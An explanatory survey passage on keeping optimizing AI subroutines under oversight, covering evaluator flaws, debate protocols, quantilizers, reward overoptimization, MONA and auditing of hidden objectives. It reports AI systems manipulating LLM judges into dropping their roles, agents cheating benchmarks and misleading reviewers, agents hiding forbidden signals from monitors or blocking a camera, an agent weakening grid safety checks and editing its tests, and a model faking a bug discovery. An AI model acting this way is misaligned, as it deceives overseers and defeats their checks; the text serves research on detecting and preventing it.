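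They took similar care with a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator cut away every part of the object that would hit a wall. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of cuts, so the team replaced it with a cloud of points that moved in tiny steps, and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor. This gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, slightly below the estimate of 1.84 for the same object but above the best earlier candidate's volume of about 1.77.

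An evaluator can also be correct but test too few cases. In one task, AlphaEvolve had to cover an n × n grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving one cell uncovered in each row and column. The instructions asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares. The search found the best tiling for every perfect square but gave uneven results for other sizes. Similarly, someone who tests firewall settings only on weekday traffic might get a firewall that fails at weekends.

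Some suspicious scores are legitimate, so an overseer who rejected every surprising result would lose some correct ones. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which constants made an inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it. The search indicated that more constants would work. The group then realized that they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, and proposed two improved inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

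The people who write the evaluator still do much of the difficult thinking. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, the mathematician is responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues probably needed less time because many of their 67 problems reduce neatly to a single number.

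### Learned judges

Two of the AlphaEvolve experiments placed a language model inside the evaluation. In the first, evolving programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to question a model that knew it. The model was told to answer only simple questions and never reveal the function. Eventually the search found questions that made it reveal the function anyway, and the best programs then competed on how quickly they could trick it. The researchers stopped the leak by limiting the model to "yes" or "no", but the model, a cheap one, often gave wrong answers.

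The second experiment was a logic puzzle. Three language models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to set rules. A program could ask two questions before choosing one of three doors, which hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee $110, but they earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then found messages that told the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully, and these earned $110 in every trial.

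The search produced a program that manipulates language models, although nobody had asked for one. The search kept whatever wording scored better, and past a certain point manipulative wording scored better than clear wording. A stronger model would be harder to trick, but a developer with stronger models would probably also use them to propose candidates.

### AI researchers that run their own trials

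Developers can combine imperfect evaluators, so that a winning candidate must also pass tests the search never used. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) applied this approach to a search for better training methods. Each AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one fault, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief, in a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw how it scored. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

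Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

c = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. If a method closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 40 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore can't score well by exploiting one benchmark and ignoring the others.

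The researchers validated the results in several ways:

- They scored methods on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the operating system kept its data out of the agents' reach.
- An automated auditor called Petri probed the trained models in conversations of up to five turns.
- They tried the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.
- They disqualified any method that clearly reduced general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.
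- A monitor read each method's code before training and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and Petri measured an improvement in almost every comparison. Petri is the more independent test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. The improvement didn't generalize when the agents optimized a single benchmark, so much of the success seems to come from using a variety of evaluators.

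Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer, with some attempts counted twice. The only cheating to reach the top three for its fault was a lucky resubmission. The monitor also relied on Claude Opus 4.8, so these figures omit any cheating that the model failed to recognize in its own kind of work. According to the paper, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

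In a further experiment, a weaker model improved a stronger one, which is closer to what an overseer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on Petri, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the search maximized a Petri score, and the reported score also comes from Petri, so this result lacks the main study's independent test.

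All this worked for faults that somebody already knew how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research also includes vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. On those tasks, AIs doing the research could produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contains errors neither people nor other AIs notice. The overseer would then be confident in a wrong conclusion, even if nobody had sabotaged the research.

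### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

For vaguer tasks, the overseer has to rely on argument. In a debate, one AI defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a human judge. The defender splits its case into smaller claims, the challenger picks the one it thinks is false, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. Amplification also splits questions into smaller ones, but a debate follows only one branch of the resulting tree.

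In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest defender says that 8,633 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a factor other than 1 that is no larger than its square root, here about 92.9, so the defender argues as follows.

- 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 92. (false)
  - It has none from 2 to 31. (true)
  - It has none from 32 to 62. (true)
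  - It has none from 63 to 92. (false)
    - It has none from 63 to 72. (true)
    - It has none from 73 to 82. (true)
    - It has none from 83 to 92. (false)

A challenger who knows that 89 divides 8,633 can follow the false claims down the tree until the judge only has to check that division. With a number as hard to factor as RSA-2048, the challenger can't do this. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, so both debaters know that one of the claims is false, but neither can tell which. Whichever range the challenger picks, the debate will almost certainly end at a true claim, and the dishonest defender will win.

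The judge can't solve this by siding with any challenger who insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because a challenger could say the same about a sound argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that arguments with flaws no one could pinpoint arose naturally in earlier experiments. Such arguments directly threaten Christiano's hope that people can judge a proposal by splitting the evaluation into small pieces, because a search for convincing arguments could find a flawed one in which every piece that anyone examines looks fine.

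### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the challenger estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of requiring it to find the flaw. The defender, now called the prover, earns its reward by showing that the estimates are wrong.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely that answer is.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, about right or too low, and then splits the question into smaller claims.
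3. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false claims. A random draw from these new probabilities settles the bet.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and bets on its probability in the same way, and the process repeats.
5. A person judges the final claim, which settles the last bet.

Suppose the prover splits the possible factors of a huge number into three ranges. The estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. It is then certain that the number isn't prime, while it gives each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 2/3. If the prover picks a range at random and bets that 2/3 is too low, it gains 1/3 when the claim is true and loses 2/3 when it is false. Its expected gain is

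(2/3 × 1/3) − (1/3 × 2/3) = 0.

To make a profit, the prover would have to know where the factor is, and it can't find the factor either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. Let d be the number of times the prover splits a claim. If its arguments meet certain conditions, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

however the estimator plays. And for every prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the average reward to at most

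(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is an error allowance that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. A prover that is right half the time therefore gets little more than half the reward of an honest one, so training should favour honesty.

The number ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to small mistakes. If each smaller claim has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ per cent chance of changing. For example, if 200 out of 300 studies find that a drug works, about 50 of those 200 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. But if an argument needs all of its q claims to be true, ρ is q, because an error in any one of them is enough to change the conclusion. Long chains of deductions are therefore a poor fit for this kind of debate and are better left to a proof checker.

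The honest prover must also be able to answer every smaller question it raises. If it can't, or if its argument is too sensitive, the protocol may reject a true answer. Such errors favor safety over competitiveness, since the overseer would lose some good ideas.

The protocol can also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's work includes the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three claims at a time and about a billion for ten. It also includes the factor 1/η². To guarantee more than 90 per cent correct answers with five rounds of splitting, η must be about 0.0003 when ρ is 2, so 1/η² is about ten million. When ρ is 4, 1/η² is about forty billion. These figures come from worst-case bounds and omit constant factors, so practical debates might need much less computation.

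The theorem assumes that the person who judges the final claim is right. It does not protect against a claim that corrupts its reader, and the risk of such claims was the reason for restricting the low-bandwidth overseer. The theorem also concerns averages over many questions, so a system could meet the bound and still give a catastrophic answer to a rare one. Even a written mathematical argument can mislead careful people for a while. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of their main theorem contained an error, which three of them found and corrected.

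### When the optimizer aims at the grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to look for a grader that can withstand this pressure. He considers a system in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. If developers succeed in making the actor care about high ratings, he argues, it will search for ways to fool the grader. He compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants his mother to judge that he is working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds more ways to win her approval without working.

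This argument also applies to amplification. Turner imagines people who spend 5,000 years evaluating each plan, and argues that some possible plans would still impair those people and make them report an enormous score. He also rejects the usual claim that evaluating a plan is easier than generating one, because he thinks it fails when the generator knows how the grader works and designs its plans to defeat it.

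The guard puzzle gives his concern some practical support. According to Georgiev and colleagues, after honest questions had failed to earn the full prize, AlphaEvolve proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself". The scoring rule correctly counted the prize money, but the program still won by manipulating the guards, so a correct scoring rule isn't enough if a capable agent can influence other parts of the test. The written proposal doesn't prove that the system valued a high score for its own sake.

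One reply to Turner is that prover-estimator debate already assumes an opponent that plays only to win. If the theorem's conditions hold, a dishonest prover gains almost nothing on average, even though the estimator needs only computation comparable, in the theorem's sense, to the prover's. This answers the claim that a grader must always lose to an equally capable actor, but not Turner's example of a plan that impairs the people judging it, because the theorem assumes their final judgement is correct.

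A second reply is that the overseer can use a grader without building anything that aims for high grades. Turner limits his argument to agents whose main aim is a high rating, and he accepts that a person choosing among three research projects runs little risk from errors in judgement. A program that compares ten thousand firewall configurations has no aims. It may still select a configuration that exploits the simulator, but it can't study the simulator or break into it. The network-defence agent can do both if it is capable enough and has access, so Turner's objection applies to it unless the overseer can keep the scorer out of its reach.

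## Do narrow objectives and weaker optimization make delegation safe?

An overseer that can't make its scorer secure could search less hard or give the subroutine a narrower task. These limits are independent. A program that tries ten billion combinations of firewall settings optimizes hard within a narrow task, while an assistant that drafts three plans for running a company and keeps the one that sounds best optimizes weakly for a broad objective.

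### Picking from the top one per cent

A program that always takes the highest-scoring action will exploit whatever flaw the score has. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) describes an alternative called a quantilizer, proposed by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The overseer starts from a distribution γ that it trusts, such as the probability that a competent person would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and picks one at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q.

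Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, and all the others become impossible. If no action has a negative cost, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of γ.

Suppose the configurations that experienced administrators write cost a company an average of £50 each in outages and break-ins. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's choices cost at most £5,000 on average, even if the simulator that scores them is badly wrong. If administrators write a disastrous configuration once in a million attempts, the quantilizer picks one at most once in 10,000. A full search has no such limit, because it will pick the disastrous configuration every time if the simulator wrongly scores it highest. Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit costs in this way.

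This bound covers even flaws nobody has thought of, whereas an overseer that tailors its search can avoid only the flaws it suspects. But the bound is useful only if disasters are very rare under γ. If one ordinary action in fifty is disastrous, a multiple of 100 guarantees nothing, because the resulting limit on the probability of disaster is greater than 1.

An agent that only has to find a good enough action might build a maximizer to find it. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under γ. This defence is weak for an amplified overseer whose assistants use powerful searches every day, because handing them a task is then ordinary. To keep the protection, developers would have to build γ from work that people did without such searches.

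### Measuring how hard a search optimizes

A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n candidates from γ and keeps the one with the highest score. A disastrous candidate can't win unless the search draws it, so the chance of a disastrous winner is at most n times the chance that a single draw is disastrous. With n = 100, the bound is the same factor of 100 as before.

KL divergence measures how far the search has moved from γ. For distributions P and Q, it is

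KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The standard formula for best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives about 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. Suppose a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 scores higher. The best of 100 answers is almost certainly 1, so the true divergence is just under log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as with long texts. When there are only a few possible answers, it can greatly overstate the divergence.

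Developers can apply a similar limit during training by subtracting a penalty from the score:

average score − β × KL(new model‖original model).

A larger β keeps the new model closer to the original. Christiano mentioned keeping the new model close to an attempted imitation of the overseer as a way to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting the overseer. He thought this might help but would be tricky.

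### Where more optimization starts to hurt

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimization against a learned score gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller models on its verdicts. They then optimized against a small model and checked the results with the large one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

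best-of-n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the small model and differ between the two methods.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats (about 150 candidates), the gain would be gone at 16 nats (about 24 million). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

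An overseer can't simply set one KL limit for every subroutine, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues also warn that a well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially with little KL. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although they suspected this depended on their training settings.

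Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on comparisons. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fit these methods when GPT-4 judged quality.

More recent work relates the limit to the amount of data behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider M comparisons between responses whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL budget, the average improvement is at most

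σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

With p = 0.1, raising the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 raises the logarithm from 4.8 to 11.0. This 500-fold increase therefore allows only about 50% more improvement, and a KL budget much above 11 nats risks overoptimization without raising the ceiling on improvement.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller scorers, using up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. The best gold score grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost as well. Both fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M.

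The ceiling applies even if every comparison is correct, so a wiser overseer can't escape it just by judging more accurately. The overseer might do better by using earlier comparisons to choose later ones, but the theory doesn't cover that case. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives no information about other responses, whereas real scorers generalize from the responses they have seen. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human preferences.

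### Rare, enormous errors

A KL limit can also fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. In that case, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while its true value stays about the same.

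Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000, and the average error among these is 2,000. A model that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 20 with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats from the original model. Giving answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times also adds about 20, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the score had a normal distribution, a divergence of 0.08 nats would raise its average by at most 0.4 standard deviations.

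KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one rare action becomes far more likely. In the first case an answer becomes 10,000 times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. The quantilizer's limit on expected harm therefore holds even when errors are heavy-tailed, but its benefit may disappear. Kwa and colleagues also studied choosing answers whose score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors can leave the selected answers no better on average than the original ones.

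Scores from the open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They scored random text and ordinary model output, then searched for text with extreme scores. A model that used the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible text, so these results don't rule out a few extreme errors.

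Light-tailed errors guarantee good results only if they are independent of true value. If a scorer is erratic about mediocre answers but exact about excellent and terrible ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers that it happens to overrate. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why Gao's curves turned down even though reward models appear to have light tails.

### A smaller job

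Breadth creates a different problem, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to make precise. An untrained robot with random controls will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective might rearrange the world to achieve it. Performance counts as catastrophic in their model if it falls below a threshold s, somewhere between these two levels. Their theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's wishes an objective must contain to be safe:

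bits ≥ (1/a) × [s log₂(s/u) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − u))].

Here u is roughly the value of pursuing an unrelated objective, and a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single outcome that is easiest to reach. If s = 0.5, u = 0.01 and a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That would be feasible, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because safe outcomes may be far rarer than in this example. The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the others, so it may overstate the difficulty of the task.

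They also prove that some optimization is better than none, even with a modest number of bits. This "Goldilocks' Law" shows that a suitable objective and optimization strength exist, but not how an overseer could find them.

The danger in the theorem comes from an agent that knows its environment and can bring about a vast range of outcomes. Developers can restrict both by making a subroutine narrow in four respects:

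- Its data. A bond-energy predictor sees molecules and measurements, and nothing about the people who will use its predictions.
- Its actions. A network-defence agent might propose changes to firewall rules without being able to install them or touch the detectors.
- Its time horizon. Developers could reward the agent for the next minute's work, so that training doesn't favour a scheme that pays off next month.
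- Its information about the overseer. An agent that doesn't know how the overseer judges its work has less chance of designing something to exploit that judgement.

A narrow task description doesn't guarantee any of these. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent asked to reduce the number of outages on an electricity grid. It does so by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests.

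### Rewarding one step at a time

The best-developed test of a short horizon comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows it. MONA rewards it only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer approves an action according to how useful they expect it to be later, but the approval mustn't depend on what actually happens afterwards. The agent can therefore learn long plans, provided the overseer can see why each step is useful.

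In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the code later passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.9 either way. In the actual experiment, ordinary training produced trivial tests and poor code. The MONA agent got a lower measured score but did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

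The second experiment used invented loan applications. An agent first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training learned to encode it in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher favourably and cast doubt on the same figures when the teacher was English. The MONA agent performed about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

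In the third, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, collecting the reward twice. With a horizon of one step, it pushed in only one box. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without the cheating.

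MONA removes the incentive for such schemes without punishing them, so an agent that already tends to write trivial tests might continue. It also does not prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that lists the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

Training an agent with MONA means giving up any strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. The MONA paper gives the example of Move 37 from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time and later proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move. The paper doesn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited.

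### A thousand calls

An overseer may use a subroutine thousands of times in one piece of work. If each of 1,000 calls fails independently with probability 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

To keep this chance below 1 per cent, each call could fail only about once in 100,000 times.

Failures may also have a common cause. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 calls share a flaw that makes them fail. The chance of any failure is then only 0.1 per cent, but the overseer would lose every result at once. The average number of failures is still one, as it is when the calls fail independently. Shared failures are less dangerous than independent ones if a single mistake is fatal, but more dangerous if the overseer relies on a majority vote or expects to learn from early mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to share flaws, and if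 a search finds an input that fools one copy, that input will probably fool the rest.

Limits on optimization also weaken over a series of actions. Suppose a disaster takes five unusual steps, each of which administrators take independently 1 per cent of the time, so that it ordinarily happens once in ten billion attempts. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses every step, and the scorer ranks the unusual one highest each time, the disaster happens on every attempt, because each of the five steps becomes 100 times as likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An overseer can avoid this multiplication by quantilizing once over complete five-step plans, which limits the chance of disaster to one in 100 million, but it must then be able to score a whole plan.

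Similarly, the KL divergence for a whole sequence is the sum of the divergences at each action. A thousand actions that each diverge by 0.01 nats from the trusted behaviour add up to 10 nats, about as much as the best-of-60,000 search in Gao's largest test.

### Narrow parts and a broad whole

In his toy model, Christiano combined two narrow searches, one for a predictor and one for a policy, into a broad agent. An overseer could assemble something similar by accident. One subroutine might predict how attackers will respond, another might propose changes to the network, and a third might score the predicted results. If the overseer runs them in a loop and keeps the sequence of changes with the highest score, it has built a long-horizon planner from parts that each handle only one step.

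The loan experiment is a small example. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the loan decision a frozen model made after taking over. The frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate with the agent, but the cheating returned anyway because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model's decision. They warn that approval from a prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

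Running many narrow subroutines doesn't by itself create an optimizer. A thousand predictions of bond energies for a reference table don't combine to optimize anything. The danger arises when the overseer uses later results to decide which earlier outputs to keep or reward. If it runs 1,000 searches of 100 candidates each and keeps the overall winner by the same score, it has run a search of 100,000 candidates. The standard formula gives 10.5 nats for the combined search, compared with 3.6 for each separate one. An overseer therefore has to count candidates and set the horizon for the whole loop.

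### How much of reinforcement learning survives

Limits on optimization hold back good strategies as much as bad ones. Best-of-100 sampling will usually draw a solution that the trusted distribution produces once in 50 attempts, but it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a solution that appears once in a million attempts.

When reinforcement learning mainly makes known solutions more reliable, modest sampling could therefore recover much of the improvement, but it could not recover new solutions like those in *ProRL*. In Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

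An overseer could try to find rarer strategies by repeating a weak search. It would train a model on the winners of a best-of-100 search, treat that model as the new trusted distribution, and search again. After three rounds, a strategy that began at one in a million could become routine. Reinforcement learning gets far from its starting point in much the same way, since each update begins from the model that the last one produced. But a disastrous strategy that scores well can become routine just as quickly, because repeated searches can raise its probability by more than the original limit of 100 times. Before each new round, the overseer would need grounds for trusting the new model that don't depend on the scores used to select its training data.

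## Can interpretability justify trusting a learned subroutine?

An overseer that can't rely on a subroutine's scores could use interpretability research, which studies how a trained network produces its output. The overseer doesn't have to understand the whole network, but informed oversight requires it to learn whatever information the network contains about whether its output is good. It must also find out whether the network is optimizing against the people who use it.

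Suppose a laboratory measured all its fluorine compounds on an old instrument that reads low. The overseer should find out whether the bond-energy predictor has learned the effect of fluorine or the effect of the instrument, but it does not need to know which weights do the arithmetic. The overseer should also find out whether the network-defence agent can tell when a detector is off and whether it takes advantage of this.

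Researchers already knew the goals of the chess and Sokoban networks in which they found planning, but an overseer looking for a hidden aim may have no idea what it is.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group that doesn't know the fault tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a language model trained on documents about supposed biases in reward models, the learned scorers that developers use in training. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and for answers that recommended bottled water. The model learned to cater to the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An overseer should worry that anything it trains against a flawed score could develop this kind of aim.

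*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams investigated the model and three found its hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. One failure doesn't prove that limited access was the cause, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) also found that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective.

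An overseer that commissions its own subroutine can keep the weights, the data and every intermediate version, which puts it in a good position to audit the subroutine. But unlike players of an auditing game, it does not know whether there is anything to find.

### Audits by AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can repeat the game and measure how often an audit succeeds. Agents could also audit subroutines for an amplified overseer, which has far more of them than people have time to inspect.

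Anthropic built three such agents. One investigates a model freely, and it solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed about half the time. The combined rate is lower, so either the copies tend to miss the same things or the combining agent doesn't always recognize the right answer.

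Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model and picks out worrying ones. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person then had to review many transcripts. Anthropic warns that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for testing, so the 42 per cent may not carry over to other models.

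*AuditBench* provides a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or writing programs that only appear to solve a problem. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

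An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the investigator's success rate with only an ordinary chat interface and with that interface plus one other tool.

| Further tool | Success (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| A second model writes many passages of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0 |
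| A second model sets up conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| A second model supplies the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6 |
| Summaries of earlier probing conversations by the auditor Petri | 30.9 |
| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3 |

The three best tools all work without reading or altering the model's activations. Tools that do read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that were trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models trained on demonstrations, and on average did worse than plain chat when the model had received the stronger training against confession.

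The investigator's success also depended heavily on how developers had trained the target. Averaged over all tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of targets and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, and no tool raised the investigator's success rate on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Distillation also trains on demonstrations, so the assistants in an amplification tree may resemble the harder targets more than the easier ones.

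Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator did not always use. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into many features, which people can often label. In a model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, it turned up features about governance and criticism of government. The investigator followed them up and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. In a model that hard-coded the answers to programming tests, it turned up features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the fault.

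Extra evidence could also mislead the investigator. When it was given Petri's summaries, it sent the target only about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these runs it tested ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the implanted fault. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

An informed overseer therefore needs both access to the relevant information and the ability to come up with the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues found that coming up with the hypothesis was much harder for the agent than checking one it already had. A stronger investigator would probably do better, but in amplification the target gets stronger too.

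### Reading words the model hasn't said

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers a more direct way to see what a language model is representing internally. At each position in a text, the model has a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The paper's method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words would become more likely in the model's output, immediately or later, if this vector changed slightly.

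Let h_ℓ be the vector after layer ℓ and h_final the vector after the last layer. The researchers calculated how a small change in the first affects the second, both at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Researchers multiply h_ℓ by J_ℓ and then apply the model's usual step for turning vectors into words, which gives a ranked list of words. The averaging picks out ideas the model could talk about in many contexts, rather than those that only affect its next word in one text. Once researchers have J_ℓ, reading a layer takes a single matrix multiplication.

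In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently computing 3² − 2. The copied text contained no numbers. Partway through a word, the lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven".

These words also affect what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of a typical concept's variance. Swapping that part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

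An overseer could use the lens to see an aim that a model doesn't state in its output. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model wrote anything about deception.

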